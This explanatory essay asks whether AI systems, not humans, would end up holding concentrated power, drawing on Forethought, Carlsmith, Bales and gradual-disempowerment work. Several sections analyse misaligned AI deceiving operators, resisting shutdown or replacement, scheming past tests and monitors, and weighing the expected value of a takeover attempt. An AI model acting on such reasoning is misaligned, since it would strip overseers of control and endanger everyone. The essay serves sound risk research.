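# Whether AI Systems Themselves, Rather Than People, Would End Up Holding Concentrated Power

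## What it means for an AI system to hold power

AI-enabled power concentration means that a small number of actors use AI to gain control over decisions that affect everyone. People usually assume these actors would be human, such as the head of an AI company, a head of state or a general. But the AI that would give such a person power would also do that person's fighting, administration and research, and some writers think that effective control would eventually pass to the AI itself. Whether it would is an open question, and an awkward one to pose, because a ruler and the AI systems that carry out the ruler's orders can look much the same from outside, whichever of them is in charge.

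Rulers have so far needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Large lawful undertakings need many people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. AI that could do all this work would remove the need to persuade people to do it. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can also run robots in place of soldiers and labourers. The *late stage* is the period in which AI does most of the work of armed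 forces, industry and research, and the dispute over who would hold power is mostly about that period.

### Misalignment and takeover

A *misaligned system* pursues aims that its developers and operators did not intend. It need not be conscious or hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that extra resources or continued operation could be useful to a system simply as a means to some other objective. An *operator-aligned system* reliably does whatever the person or group controlling it wants. A system that faithfully helps a dictator to abolish elections is aligned in this sense, and its developers could have solved every technical problem they set themselves.

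In a *human takeover*, one person or a small group uses AI to gain effective control. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain effective control against the wishes of the people they were built to serve. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong survey of research directions, reproduces a comparison of the two by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report. Both scenarios begin with humanity developing superhuman AI and end with that AI seizing power. They differ in whether the AI is misaligned and power-seeking or controlled by a small group, which determines for whom it seizes power. The AI could use the same weapons, hacking and persuasion in either case.

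Trying to get power is different from having it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reserves the term "takeover-seeking" for an AI or set of AIs actively trying to take over the world, and lists more moderate conduct alongside it, such as interfering with shutdown or deceiving people. A system can engage in this more moderate conduct and still hold hardly any power if its operators notice and switch it off.

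An *AI-dependent regime* falls between the two takeovers and involves no seizure of power. It is a government whose human rulers are formally in command but cannot check, overrule or replace the AI systems that carry out their rule. A *hand-off* occurs when effective control passes from a human group to AI systems, whether or not the humans notice.

### Hadshar's grid

Hadshar sorted these possibilities on a grid in a set of research notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*. One axis shows who ends up with the power, from humans to AIs. The other shows whether anyone was trying to bring the result about, from power-seeking to "emergent". The grid is roughly as follows, with an example in each corner.

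| | Humans end up with power | AI systems end up with power |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody sought it** | A head of state uses loyal AI to seize full control of the government | A misaligned system takes control from its operators |
| **It emerged** | Governments draw most of their revenue from AI companies and come to serve them instead of voters | People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them (*gradual disempowerment*) |

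A commenter objected to the second axis, arguing that any system that survives must seek power in some way. Hadshar conceded that "emergent" was vague and explained that she meant to distinguish an actor consciously working towards concentrated power from a result that no one planned. She thinks the axis correlates fairly well with speed, since planned seizures tend to be quicker, but that the two are not the same. She places a cabal of politicians with a ten-year plan to slide into dictatorship near the power-seeking end, even though the process is slow. She places near the other end a case in which competing developers fail to hold back extreme persuasion technology until defences exist, even if this takes only a few months.

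She treats both axes as spectra and sees little use in insisting on sharp boundaries, since most scenarios will contain some of each type. An invented scenario in her 80,000 Hours profile shows how similar neighbouring cases can be. A company called Apex AI supplies the systems that advise a US government council on AI. By 2035 the AI systems of Apex and one other company draft most of the council's proposals, their models evaluate the options, and their security protocols determine what information reaches the other members. The executives get their way through small nudges, without having to seize power, so the concentrated power is still in human hands. If the systems' aims had drifted some way from those of the executives, the power would lie with the systems instead, even though every meeting might go exactly as before for years.

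Hadshar also doubts that rule by a few humans is obviously better than rule by AI, and she has asked people who hold that view to make the case. Which kind of rule is more likely to last is a separate question. Most of the difficulty in answering it comes from the blurred middle of her grid, and calling that middle a spectrum does not establish where a given regime falls on it.

### Concentration or shift

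In her notes, Hadshar also draws a distinction that discussions of AI takeover often skip. If humans lose power to AI, the result may be a *concentration*, in which a small number of actors hold most of the power, or a *power shift*, in which many actors still share power but none of them is human. Both an AI takeover and gradual disempowerment could end either way, and Hadshar says she has no strong view on which is more likely.

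The claim that AI systems would end up holding concentrated power has two parts. People would have to lose control to AI systems, and that control would have to be concentrated. Evidence for one part is not evidence for the other. In an economy where AI systems with different aims competed and traded with one another while ignoring people, only the first part would be true.

AI actors are hard to count. Forethought expects that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system, and it notes that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. A million copies that share an aim and act together are politically a single actor, while systems from rival developers with different aims are separate actors. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers, which would make it harder for any one system to gain control.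 If humans lost control anyway, power would seem more likely to shift to several systems than to concentrate in one.

### Three tests of who holds power

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Under the resulting *conflict test*, the party with power is the one whose wish prevails when two parties want different things. The LessWrong survey draws a related distinction between power-to, the ability to produce an effect, and power-over, the ability to make people do what they do not want to do. A bulldozer has a little power-to and late-stage AI has a great deal by definition, but the conflict test is about power-over.

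Its weakness is that it needs a conflict. A system that has carried out every order so far may be obedient, or it may not yet have received an order it would resist. A *replacement test* helps here: who can remove whom and install a substitute? Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not amount to a loss of power, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A president who lets AI run the tax office has lost nothing important so long as he can dismiss it and still collect taxes. The formal right to dismiss it is worth little if tax collection would then stop. Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency among the ways power becomes entrenched, by which they mean that AI has become essential to a society's functioning or that the alternatives have disappeared.

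The remaining test, the *knowledge test*, is who controls what the other party knows. Stead and Hobbs count control over facts and knowledge as a form of power, alongside political, economic and military power. Steven Lukes, a political theorist recommended in the survey on LessWrong, argued that power can work by shaping what people want, so that they never resist. An adviser who controls everything a ruler reads may never have to win an argument, so the knowledge test can overturn a result from the conflict test.

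The first case is a ruler with obedient AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a head of state who has the AI in government and the military trained to be loyal to him rather than to the constitution. This is an example of *singular loyalty*, which means openly building AI to obey a person or small group instead of an institution or the law. If the head of state later cancels an election, the systems comply. He holds power on all three tests, because he wins every conflict, including those with his own officials, can have any system retrained or withdrawn, and can ask the systems what they are doing and get a true answer. But he has only as much reason to believe that answer as he has to believe the systems are loyal, and if he has dismissed the human experts who could inspect them, he has no one to check.

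Suppose next that the ruler cannot check the AI systems at all. Open conflict may never occur, because he chooses among options the systems prepared, based on facts they supplied. He also cannot replace them, because no staff remain who could do the work in the meantime. This is an AI-dependent regime, and its ruler has lost power by the tests of replacement and knowledge. But he can lose power in this way without anyone gaining it in the full sense, because Weber's definition requires an actor with a will, and a system with no preference about how the country is governed has nothing to impose. If the system does have a preference, the ruler may discover it only when he gives an order that goes against it.

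An AI system that pursues its own aims may or may not hold power. While its operators can detect and remove it, it is misaligned but weak, and has good reason to behave well. It holds power once it can win an open conflict with its operators, prevent its own replacement and withhold information from them. Forethought mentions in passing that people who unwittingly fail to align their AI might stage a coup with it and succeed for a time, until the AI seizes power itself. Just after such a coup, the new ruler would sincerely say he was in charge, and an observer who relied only on the conflict test would agree, because the AI would still be obeying his orders.

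### Who is best placed, and when

The claim under examination is that AI developers are best placed to take power early in AI's development, states and their militaries later, and AI systems last.

The early part of this sequence has fairly wide support. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* argues that if the future depends on AI, the heads of AI companies are well placed to usurp power. They have the most capable systems before anyone else does. Hadshar expects governments to want more control as the technology becomes more consequential, possibly to the point of merging development into a single national or international project. Armed forces matter later still, because three of the four ways Forethought describes to stage a coup with military AI work only after the state has deployed autonomous weapons widely. AI systems come last because their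 position depends on how much people have already handed over to them.

In one of the two scenarios in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the government partly nationalises AI before the point of no return, and the company head becomes one of several members of an oversight committee. In the other, misaligned AIs end up outside any human's control.

The sequence is only a loose forecast of who wins. A company head might give early systems a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, and have those systems pass it on to their successors until it reaches the army's systems. He would then have decided the later contest during the earlier one. Forethought's fourth route, rapidly and secretly building a private robot force, needs no prior military deployment and could let a developer act before the state's turn comes. The stages may also overlap. Forethought expects that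 many dangerous capabilities might appear at about the same time once AI can automate its own development, and if the whole sequence takes only months, no one may have time to take a turn. These objections still leave a weaker claim, that the more of the work AI does, the better placed it is compared with any human.

In the late stage, AI systems have the means and the opportunity to take power almost by definition, whether or not they have a motive. They have the means because they operate the weapons, factories and laboratories, and the opportunity to the extent that no person or institution outside them could stop them. In a later essay, from 2025, Carlsmith describes a condition of "global vulnerability", in which humanity keeps its power only through some mixture of AIs not choosing to seek it and people restricting the AIs' options. He thinks humanity may well be able to avoid a single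 AI so superior that it could easily take over the world, but that global vulnerability looks much harder to avoid if AI development continues unabated.

There is some room to doubt that AI systems would have the opportunity to hold power. Forethought proposes off-switches for autonomous weapons that do not rely on the AI behaving well, and a state that kept them working into the late stage would keep some control over its systems. But every restriction that fails, or that a government drops in a hurry, makes the outcome depend more on the systems' goals.

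Carlsmith expects AI agents by default to plan, and to care about results over a long enough period for power to be useful to them, or at least to come close to this, because companies want AI that can run a project or a business unaided. He finds it much less clear whether seeking power would then be the best choice from the system's own point of view, and this is where the disagreement about motive begins. The answer depends on how content the system is with its ordinary work, how much it dislikes the steps a takeover would require, and how likely it is to fail. In the late stage, failure is less likely, and with many paths open the system can more easily find one it does not mind taking. Whether it seeks power then depends mostly on its aims. An AI-dependent regime is the exception, because its rulers could lose effective control to systems that never sought it.

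## The argument that a misaligned system would take power from those who deployed it

The case for expecting AI systems to seek power starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power because it would help with nearly any of those goals. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, illustrates this with money. More money could help a system for trading shares, a system for finding medicines and a system with some strange aim that nobody intended. Since additional money would usually help further, they might not stop at a modest sum.

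A system does not have to like power for the thesis to apply. Carlsmith allows that training might teach a system to value power for its own sake, but he leaves that case aside because it depends on specific guesses about how training forms motives. The argument needs further steps to show that a system would try to take power because power is useful. Most employees could find a use for their employer's money, but most do not steal it.

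### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out those steps as six premises about the period up to 2070. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, is sceptical of the argument but treats this as a leading formulation of it. The premises are roughly these:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what gaining power would do for them.
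2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever they encounter in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in total, until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
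6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so a reader can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of the conclusion. Someone who gave every premise 80% would give the conclusion about 26%. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

The last premise is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be, which has no bearing on who would hold power. The claim that all of humanity loses power is stronger than this question requires, because a misaligned system could displace a dictator whose subjects had already lost any say in government. It would then hold his power even if it did nothing further to them. The claim is also too weak in another respect, because Carlsmith counts power-seeking in total. Many unconnected systems could together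 cause the loss, and power would then have passed to AI without being concentrated in any one system. He notes that he focuses less than some other writers on scenarios in which a single actor comes to dominate the world.

The premise about superficially attractive systems explains why anyone would arm a system that was going to turn on them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says a president would be unwise to give a robot army to AI he knew was misaligned, but might well do so if he wrongly believed he had aligned it.

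Carlsmith contrasts deploying a misaligned system with an accident at a nuclear plant. Contamination is hard to clean up and tends to spread, but a capable system with the wrong objectives could also anticipate efforts to contain it and work against them.

### When an attempt is worth making

Carlsmith later decided that his 2021 report had been too vague about incentives. Even if part of a system's motivation favours power, other parts may count against it. His 2025 essay therefore compares a system's best option for going rogue with its best non-rogue option, and names four factors that affect the comparison. *Satisfaction* is how good the system finds the non-rogue option. *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would gain by going rogue. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that power, and *failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

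He illustrates these with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but if she succeeds she will have to abandon her normal life and live abroad under another name. Many people in her position would not try. Whether she does depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

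Suppose, for illustration, that a system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and continued compliance at 0.4. If its chance of success is *p*, the expected value of an attempt is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the system gains from trying only when its chance of success exceeds 40%. With the same aims, it would comply at a 5% chance of success, when an attempt is worth 0.05, and attempt a takeover at a 60% chance, when an attempt is worth 0.6.

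The table changes one of the system's attitudes at a time.

| Assumption | Value of complying | Chance of success needed | Attempt at 5% | Attempt at 60% | Attempt at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | above 40% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| More content with its ordinary work | 0.7 | above 70% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Values failure at −1 | 0.4 | above 70% | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
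| Dislikes the steps so much that success is worth only 0.5 | 0.4 | above 80% | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.475 |

Any one of the three changes is enough to make the system comply at 60%, but none is enough at 95%. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument depends on something like the 95% case. It assumes a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other areas big enough to allow "complete world domination". With such a lead, the possibility of failure hardly matters, and even a slight preference for having taken over is enough for the system to try.

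One of Bostrom's examples depends on the assumption that taking over the world would have almost no downside for the system. In the example, a system tasked with making a single paperclip takes over the world to be more certain that it has succeeded. But if the system already assigns a 99.9% probability to the paperclip existing, a takeover can raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. A 1% risk that people will switch it off and destroy the paperclip should then be enough to stop it from trying.

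A strong enough inhibition could stop even a system that was certain to succeed, because complying is better if the steps are so distasteful that success is worth less than 0.4. The usual reply is that a very capable system will find a route that its inhibitions do not cover, such as misleading people in a way that falls outside its own definition of lying. Carlsmith partly accepts this. But he suggests that if developers can give a system the inhibitions they choose, they can also forbid hacking, manipulation and takeover itself, which may close off most of the routes. Much therefore depends on how well developers can shape a system's motives, which is itself in dispute.

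### What changes in the late stage

Early on, a misaligned system might control nothing outside its data centre. To take power, it might have to escape its operators, raise money, acquire factories and build or capture weapons. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, it has about a 6% chance of completing all four. If its operators have already given it the money, factories and weapons because it managed them better than people did, it only has to escape, and its chance of taking power is 50%. With the values in the starting case, the system complies in the first situation and rebels in the second.

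The late stage matters so much to the argument because a system with little left to seize needs only to stop obeying on matters that affect its goals and to prevent anyone from replacing it. It also has fewer inhibitions to overcome, since it already operates the equipment lawfully and does not have to break into it.

The ruler can therefore learn little from a long record of obedience, since a misaligned system whose chances of taking power had always been poor would have the same record as an operator-aligned one. Testers can offer a model a simulated army to see whether it seeks power, but a capable model may recognise the simulation. The same reasoning suggests that the ruler could keep off-switches in working order, divide control of the weapons, or make ordinary service more satisfactory to the system. He could also make a failed attempt worse for it, though Carlsmith urges great caution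 about this on ethical and practical grounds.

In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one commenter argues that violent takeover is usually a bad choice even for an AI that does not share human values. War is expensive and may end in defeat, other AIs would resist, and the AI could instead grow rich lawfully by selling its services. Another commenter replies that these drawbacks are already part of the question of how easily the system could win. In the numbers above, the prospect of lawful wealth raises the value of complying, and the prospect of resistance lowers the chance of success. The first commenter concedes that the objection does not cover a peaceful, lawful takeover in which people voluntarily hand over control. A ruler might reasonably worry about that too, since there would be no attack to repel.

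### Whether the builder would rule or die

Some people who fear misaligned AI think that whoever builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost everything, is more likely to die with everyone else than to rule. They argue first that such a system would be hard to instruct. Suppose a ruler tells it to double the country's electricity supply as fast as possible. If it followed his words literally, it might flood every valley and cover the farmland with solar panels. He could list exceptions, but he could never list them all, so the system would have to use its own judgement on whatever he left out.

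A system that follows his intentions must instead work out whether he would rather lose a famous forest or wait another year, and what he would want done about the people blocking the road. He has probably not thought about most of this. His answers may contradict one another or depend on how the system words its questions. Unless the system cares about what he would want on reflection, it can lead him towards orders that are convenient to carry out, and he might issue commands for years without really deciding anything.

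On this view, a ruler stays in charge only if developers have captured his considered wishes almost exactly, and with a system this powerful, even a small error would almost always kill him and everyone else. Proponents accept that fully solving alignment would make permanent human tyranny a serious danger, but they think developers are much further from solving it than would-be rulers suppose.

The claim about steering is more convincing than the claim about death. A ruler who relies on one very persuasive adviser can lose his independence without anyone making a catastrophic error. For near misses to kill everyone, the system would have to act on an enormous scale before anybody could correct it. Rulers already govern through officials who understand their wishes imperfectly, and they get by because no official can do everything at once. Carlsmith similarly observes that nobody can be trusted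 with unlimited power, so societies teach people that crime is wrong and also make it hard to get away with. He expects some mixture of the two to remain useful with AI, although superintelligence could create imbalances of power that the usual methods cannot handle.

Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons may well require less capable AI than killing everyone would, in which case a dictator could rule for some time before any system could remove him. Even if the prediction that superintelligence would kill its builders is correct, a human takeover could still come first.

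### How much power a takeover requires

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain substantial power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs, a question he thinks other writers have neglected. People would not necessarily lose power, because instrumental convergence is about power-to, the ability to get things done, and one party can gain that without taking it from another. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich while everyone else becomes healthier. Illegitimate power over people does come at their expense, but it takes further argument to show that AI systems would acquire it.

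Bales distinguishes three ways in which people might lose. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, *incapacitation* means that they can no longer build good lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement* means that humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. How much people would lose depends heavily on the scope of the systems' goals. A system that has to advise on one share trade within the next minute has little reason to seek power, but one whose goal is to make money, with no limit on the amount or the time, might treat even slight human interference as a loss. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop unlimited goals.

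A system might want control over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Either reason applies only if the system is strong enough to control people but still has a use for their work or something to fear from them. Bales calls this range of strength the "Goldilocks zone" and doubts that it must exist. Force also has to serve the system better than trade. People under attack could fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, or ally with some systems against others, so a cautious system might prefer to trade. People could also lose out if a system took the resources they need, which doesn't require this balance of strength but does require the system to want a great deal.

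Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment follow only if AI systems become extremely powerful. He thinks the case for expecting such disempowerment is relatively strong if future systems are vastly more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

This is a serious objection to the claim that everyone would die, but it gives less reason to think a ruler would be safe. In the late stage, AI already does most of the work, so he has little labour to offer in trade, and the main threat he poses is that he might switch the system off or retrain it. The system could remove that threat by deceiving a small office or disabling a few controls, without harming the population. Even a system with a limited goal could have reason to do this if he stood in its way.

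Bales also describes a future in which people keep a flourishing Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He counts this as disenfranchisement because people would have no say in most of what happened. A dictator could be in a similar position within his own country, safe and free to decide anything that did not affect the systems' goals.

### An army of hundreds of systems

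A real army would probably use many AI systems rather than the single one discussed so far. Davidson told AXRP that he imagines hundreds of different systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment and interacting in complicated ways. He does not expect a company's general-purpose model to control every drone and robot directly.

Davidson was describing an AI company planning a coup. The company would need its model to help design this equipment so that the company ultimately controlled all of it. The military's contractors might have people or less capable AI review the designs, and the armed forces would be looking for signs of foreign sabotage. Davidson does not know how hard this would be but suspects it might be very hard.

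A misaligned model would face the same obstacle with less help. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before successful *scheming*, in which a misaligned system hides its aims from the people who made it. Conspirators could use a million capable AIs to prepare a model to pass particular tests, whereas a scheming model would have to work out on its own what the tests were and when it was safe to act. It would probably be at the same disadvantage in hiding weaknesses in a weapons network.

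Still, a plotter would not need to control the whole network. Davidson thinks the secret loyalty of only 10% of the military's AI systems might be enough if the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. Engineers could easily defend that default, since the alternative is weapons that choose a side. A fragmented army therefore protects a ruler only if some of the other systems, or the people who command them, would resist the plotter.

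Varied equipment can still come from a single source. The drones might run on hundreds of different programs that one model had written. Several suppliers make weapons today, and they would have to collude to stage a coup, but Davidson thinks the market for the most advanced AI could shrink to one, two or three companies. He warns that if a single project's AI designed all the weapons, the project would become a single point of failure. This possibility weakens the objection a good deal, though even a common designer would need to get its hidden weaknesses past every reviewer.

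### Rivals that might fail together

Separate developers offer better protection, at least in principle. Carlsmith points out that by the time the first superintelligent system arrived, slightly weaker systems would already have improved computer security and might be monitoring the new system, while rival projects would have powerful systems of their own. An attempt to take power that would succeed against human guards might fail against these systems.

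Such rivals would be no help only if more of them also went wrong. To cooperate in a takeover, they would need a way to coordinate and a reason to prefer one another to the humans, who could also offer a deal. They would also have to divide the proceeds. In the earlier example, if two systems each value half of the world at 0.5, the minimum chance of success at which either gains from joining rises from 40% to 80%. If they rebelled without cooperating, they would have to do so at around the same time, or people could deal with one before the next began.

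The main reply is that systems with a shared origin may share a flaw. Copies of one model will nearly always be aligned or misaligned together. Carlsmith thinks some of this correlation plausibly extends to later generations of a model, and to models that different companies train by similar methods. Suppose a takeover requires five systems to be misaligned, and each has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 3%. If a single flaw in a common training method determines whether they are all misaligned, the chance is 50%. A ruler who buys from five suppliers cannot easily tell whether the systems' flaws are independent. The same worry applies to using one AI to monitor another, because the monitor may recognise a dangerous action and approve it anyway.

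However, systems with the same flaw would not necessarily cooperate. Carlsmith compares copies of a model that each want power for themselves to clones of a selfish psychopath, who would have good reason to distrust one another. If such systems all stopped obeying people at once, the ruler would lose his power, but the systems might then spend years fighting or bargaining over it. A shared flaw is therefore better evidence that people would lose control than that any one system would gain it.

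Carlsmith notes that some checks, such as looking for back doors in code or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious, do not seem to require a capable agent that plans toward long-term goals, and that people can verify the properties of some simpler tools themselves. They would need to keep employing experts to do this while AI did nearly all the other technical work.

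## Rulers who come to depend on AI without being overthrown

Once AI does expert work better and more cheaply than people, a government has little reason to keep paying human experts. If it lets them go, it may become an AI-dependent regime without any system rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people as a whole might similarly lose their say in how society runs, even if no AI sought power and every system did what its user asked. They also presented the argument at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument rests on reasoning and historical comparison, not experiments.

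Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or refusing to buy something. Another is that economies and states need human work, so an economy or state that treats people badly enough eventually damages itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than deliberate steering to keep society serving people, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

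### The economy, culture and the state

The economy serves most people today because they are both its workers and its customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI can do nearly every job, companies will pay for AI instead of workers, and companies that wait for a person to approve each decision will lose business to competitors that do not. People will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so human skills may start to disappear before AI has fully replaced them.

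Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits, perhaps better than today, but their choices direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity.

Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful an ideology could become. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read most material, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined its followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the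 text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it so easily.

AI could also free the state from its dependence on taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government could draw most of its revenue from AI profits, automate much of its police and army, and have AI draft and interpret its laws. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which is funded by oil or a similar resource and so depends less on its citizens. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that oil provides roughly 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because oil provides a fairly low share of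 its revenue. If the low share is the reason, Norway's example is not very reassuring, since Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

Each of these losses can speed up the others. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and on persuading the public to accept more automation, which raises their profits again. A tax on AI that funds an income for everyone would keep people from starving, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Passing it early would help, but later governments would still have to keep it.

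The feedback could also work in people's favour. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson says he could not see why three systems that start out serving people would not keep one another doing so. People who own the capital can pay for the culture they like and tax the AI systems that earn money. He suggests that the state could avoid redistributing income every year by giving everyone money to invest and letting them spend only the returns. Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights depend on the state to enforce them.

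*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If mass unemployment or political collapse disrupted chip factories and power supplies, the process might stall before AI could run everything. A state that had already automated its supply chains would be less vulnerable to such a disruption.

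### Whether the elite would lose control too

The argument so far explains how most people might lose their leverage, but it explains much less well why the heads of AI companies and governments would lose theirs. Human labour could become worthless while a few people still owned the companies and commanded the armies. Davidson therefore thinks that without misaligned AI, gradual disempowerment would lead to a concentration of power among humans. He asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would compete so hard that they all lost control, when each could ask a truthful AI where their policies were leading. After only a couple of days on the subject, he guessed that it is ten times less likely for every human to lose power despite solved alignment than for a few people to concentrate power or for misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe.

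Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Much of British government still acts in the name of a king who has hardly any say in it. In the thirteenth century the king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Today's tax office, which descends from that system, collects revenue for "His Majesty" without consulting him. Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people really control a large state or company, because the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than it serves them.

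Another commenter objected that English kings had not lost their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way knowing what might happen if they refused. By this account, the closest equivalent would be a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others. The British example shows that a title can survive for centuries after its holders lose their power, but it gives much less reason to think that a ruler would fail to notice the loss.

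Another disagreement is about whom government AI would obey. Kulveit expects it to serve institutions, so officials would come to approve whatever their institution's systems proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which he thinks both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asks why the people at the top would not see the problem coming and change the systems' goals. A democracy might forbid them to do so to prevent a dictatorship, but an established dictator would face no such obstacle. Kulveit's argument is therefore less persuasive for a regime that already has *singular loyalty*.

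A dictator could still lose control by accepting a bad bargain. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterward. Rivals who refused similar terms might fall behind, which would push them to accept too. They could all agree to refuse, but they would have to decide how to split the benefits of cooperating, and no split is obviously correct. Davidson is more optimistic because only a few parties would need to agree, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate.

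### How an AI-dependent regime could form

Suppose a president has a food ministry with 10,000 staff. In her first year, an AI system summarizes the provincial reports for her every morning. Officials still read the originals and sometimes tell her that the summary missed something. By the third year, the system also drafts her options. She can choose any of three plans for dealing with a shortage, but she never hears of a fourth that the system left out. By the sixth year, it carries out whichever plan she picks, paying suppliers and directing deliveries, and then reports on how well the plan worked.

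The ministry has meanwhile stopped hiring, and by the tenth year the last officials who knew how to distribute food have retired. If the system reports that a province has enough to eat, the president has to suspect that something is wrong before she sends someone to look, and one visitor can inspect only a few towns.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes this as separating the right to decide from the capacity to govern. The president keeps the right, while the capacity passes to whatever filters her information and prepares her decisions. Each step can be reasonable, because approving a polished draft takes much less work than rebuilding the evidence behind it. Niu takes the mechanism from the history of imperial China, where emperors could not read every report and relied on others to choose among them. This can happen to the president without any system deceiving her, since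 a system might simply leave out the kinds of detail she had never asked about.

Rulers could start to depend on AI while people still hold every government post. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI that works alone. A president would probably promote a minister who relied on AI over one who insisted on reading everything, because the minister who relied on AI would get more done. If the assistants shaped the ministers' judgements, government policy could already drift from what people would have chosen for themselves.

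Armed forces are under even more pressure to rely on AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and perhaps cheaper, and will see refusal as irresponsible. As AI took over more of the work, operations would become too complex for people to oversee. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that removing AI from the military would then endanger the country, so the government would have to keep relying on it.

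Taking the work back also becomes harder with time. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) attributes this to lost expertise and money already spent on the system. Suppose the president needs five years to train new officials and the country has two months of food in store. She can legally switch the system off, but doing so would cause a famine. But if she can train the officials while the system keeps running, she can recover control in five years. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of reversing it. The president's position becomes much worse if the system controls the training budget, or if no one remains who could teach the new officials.

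Her loss of control might also benefit another person. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* notes that outside suppliers often constrain how governments use AI. If the supplier of the food system can alter it and the president cannot, the head of that company may have gained the power she lost. AI systems would hold that power only if the supplier could not check or correct them either.

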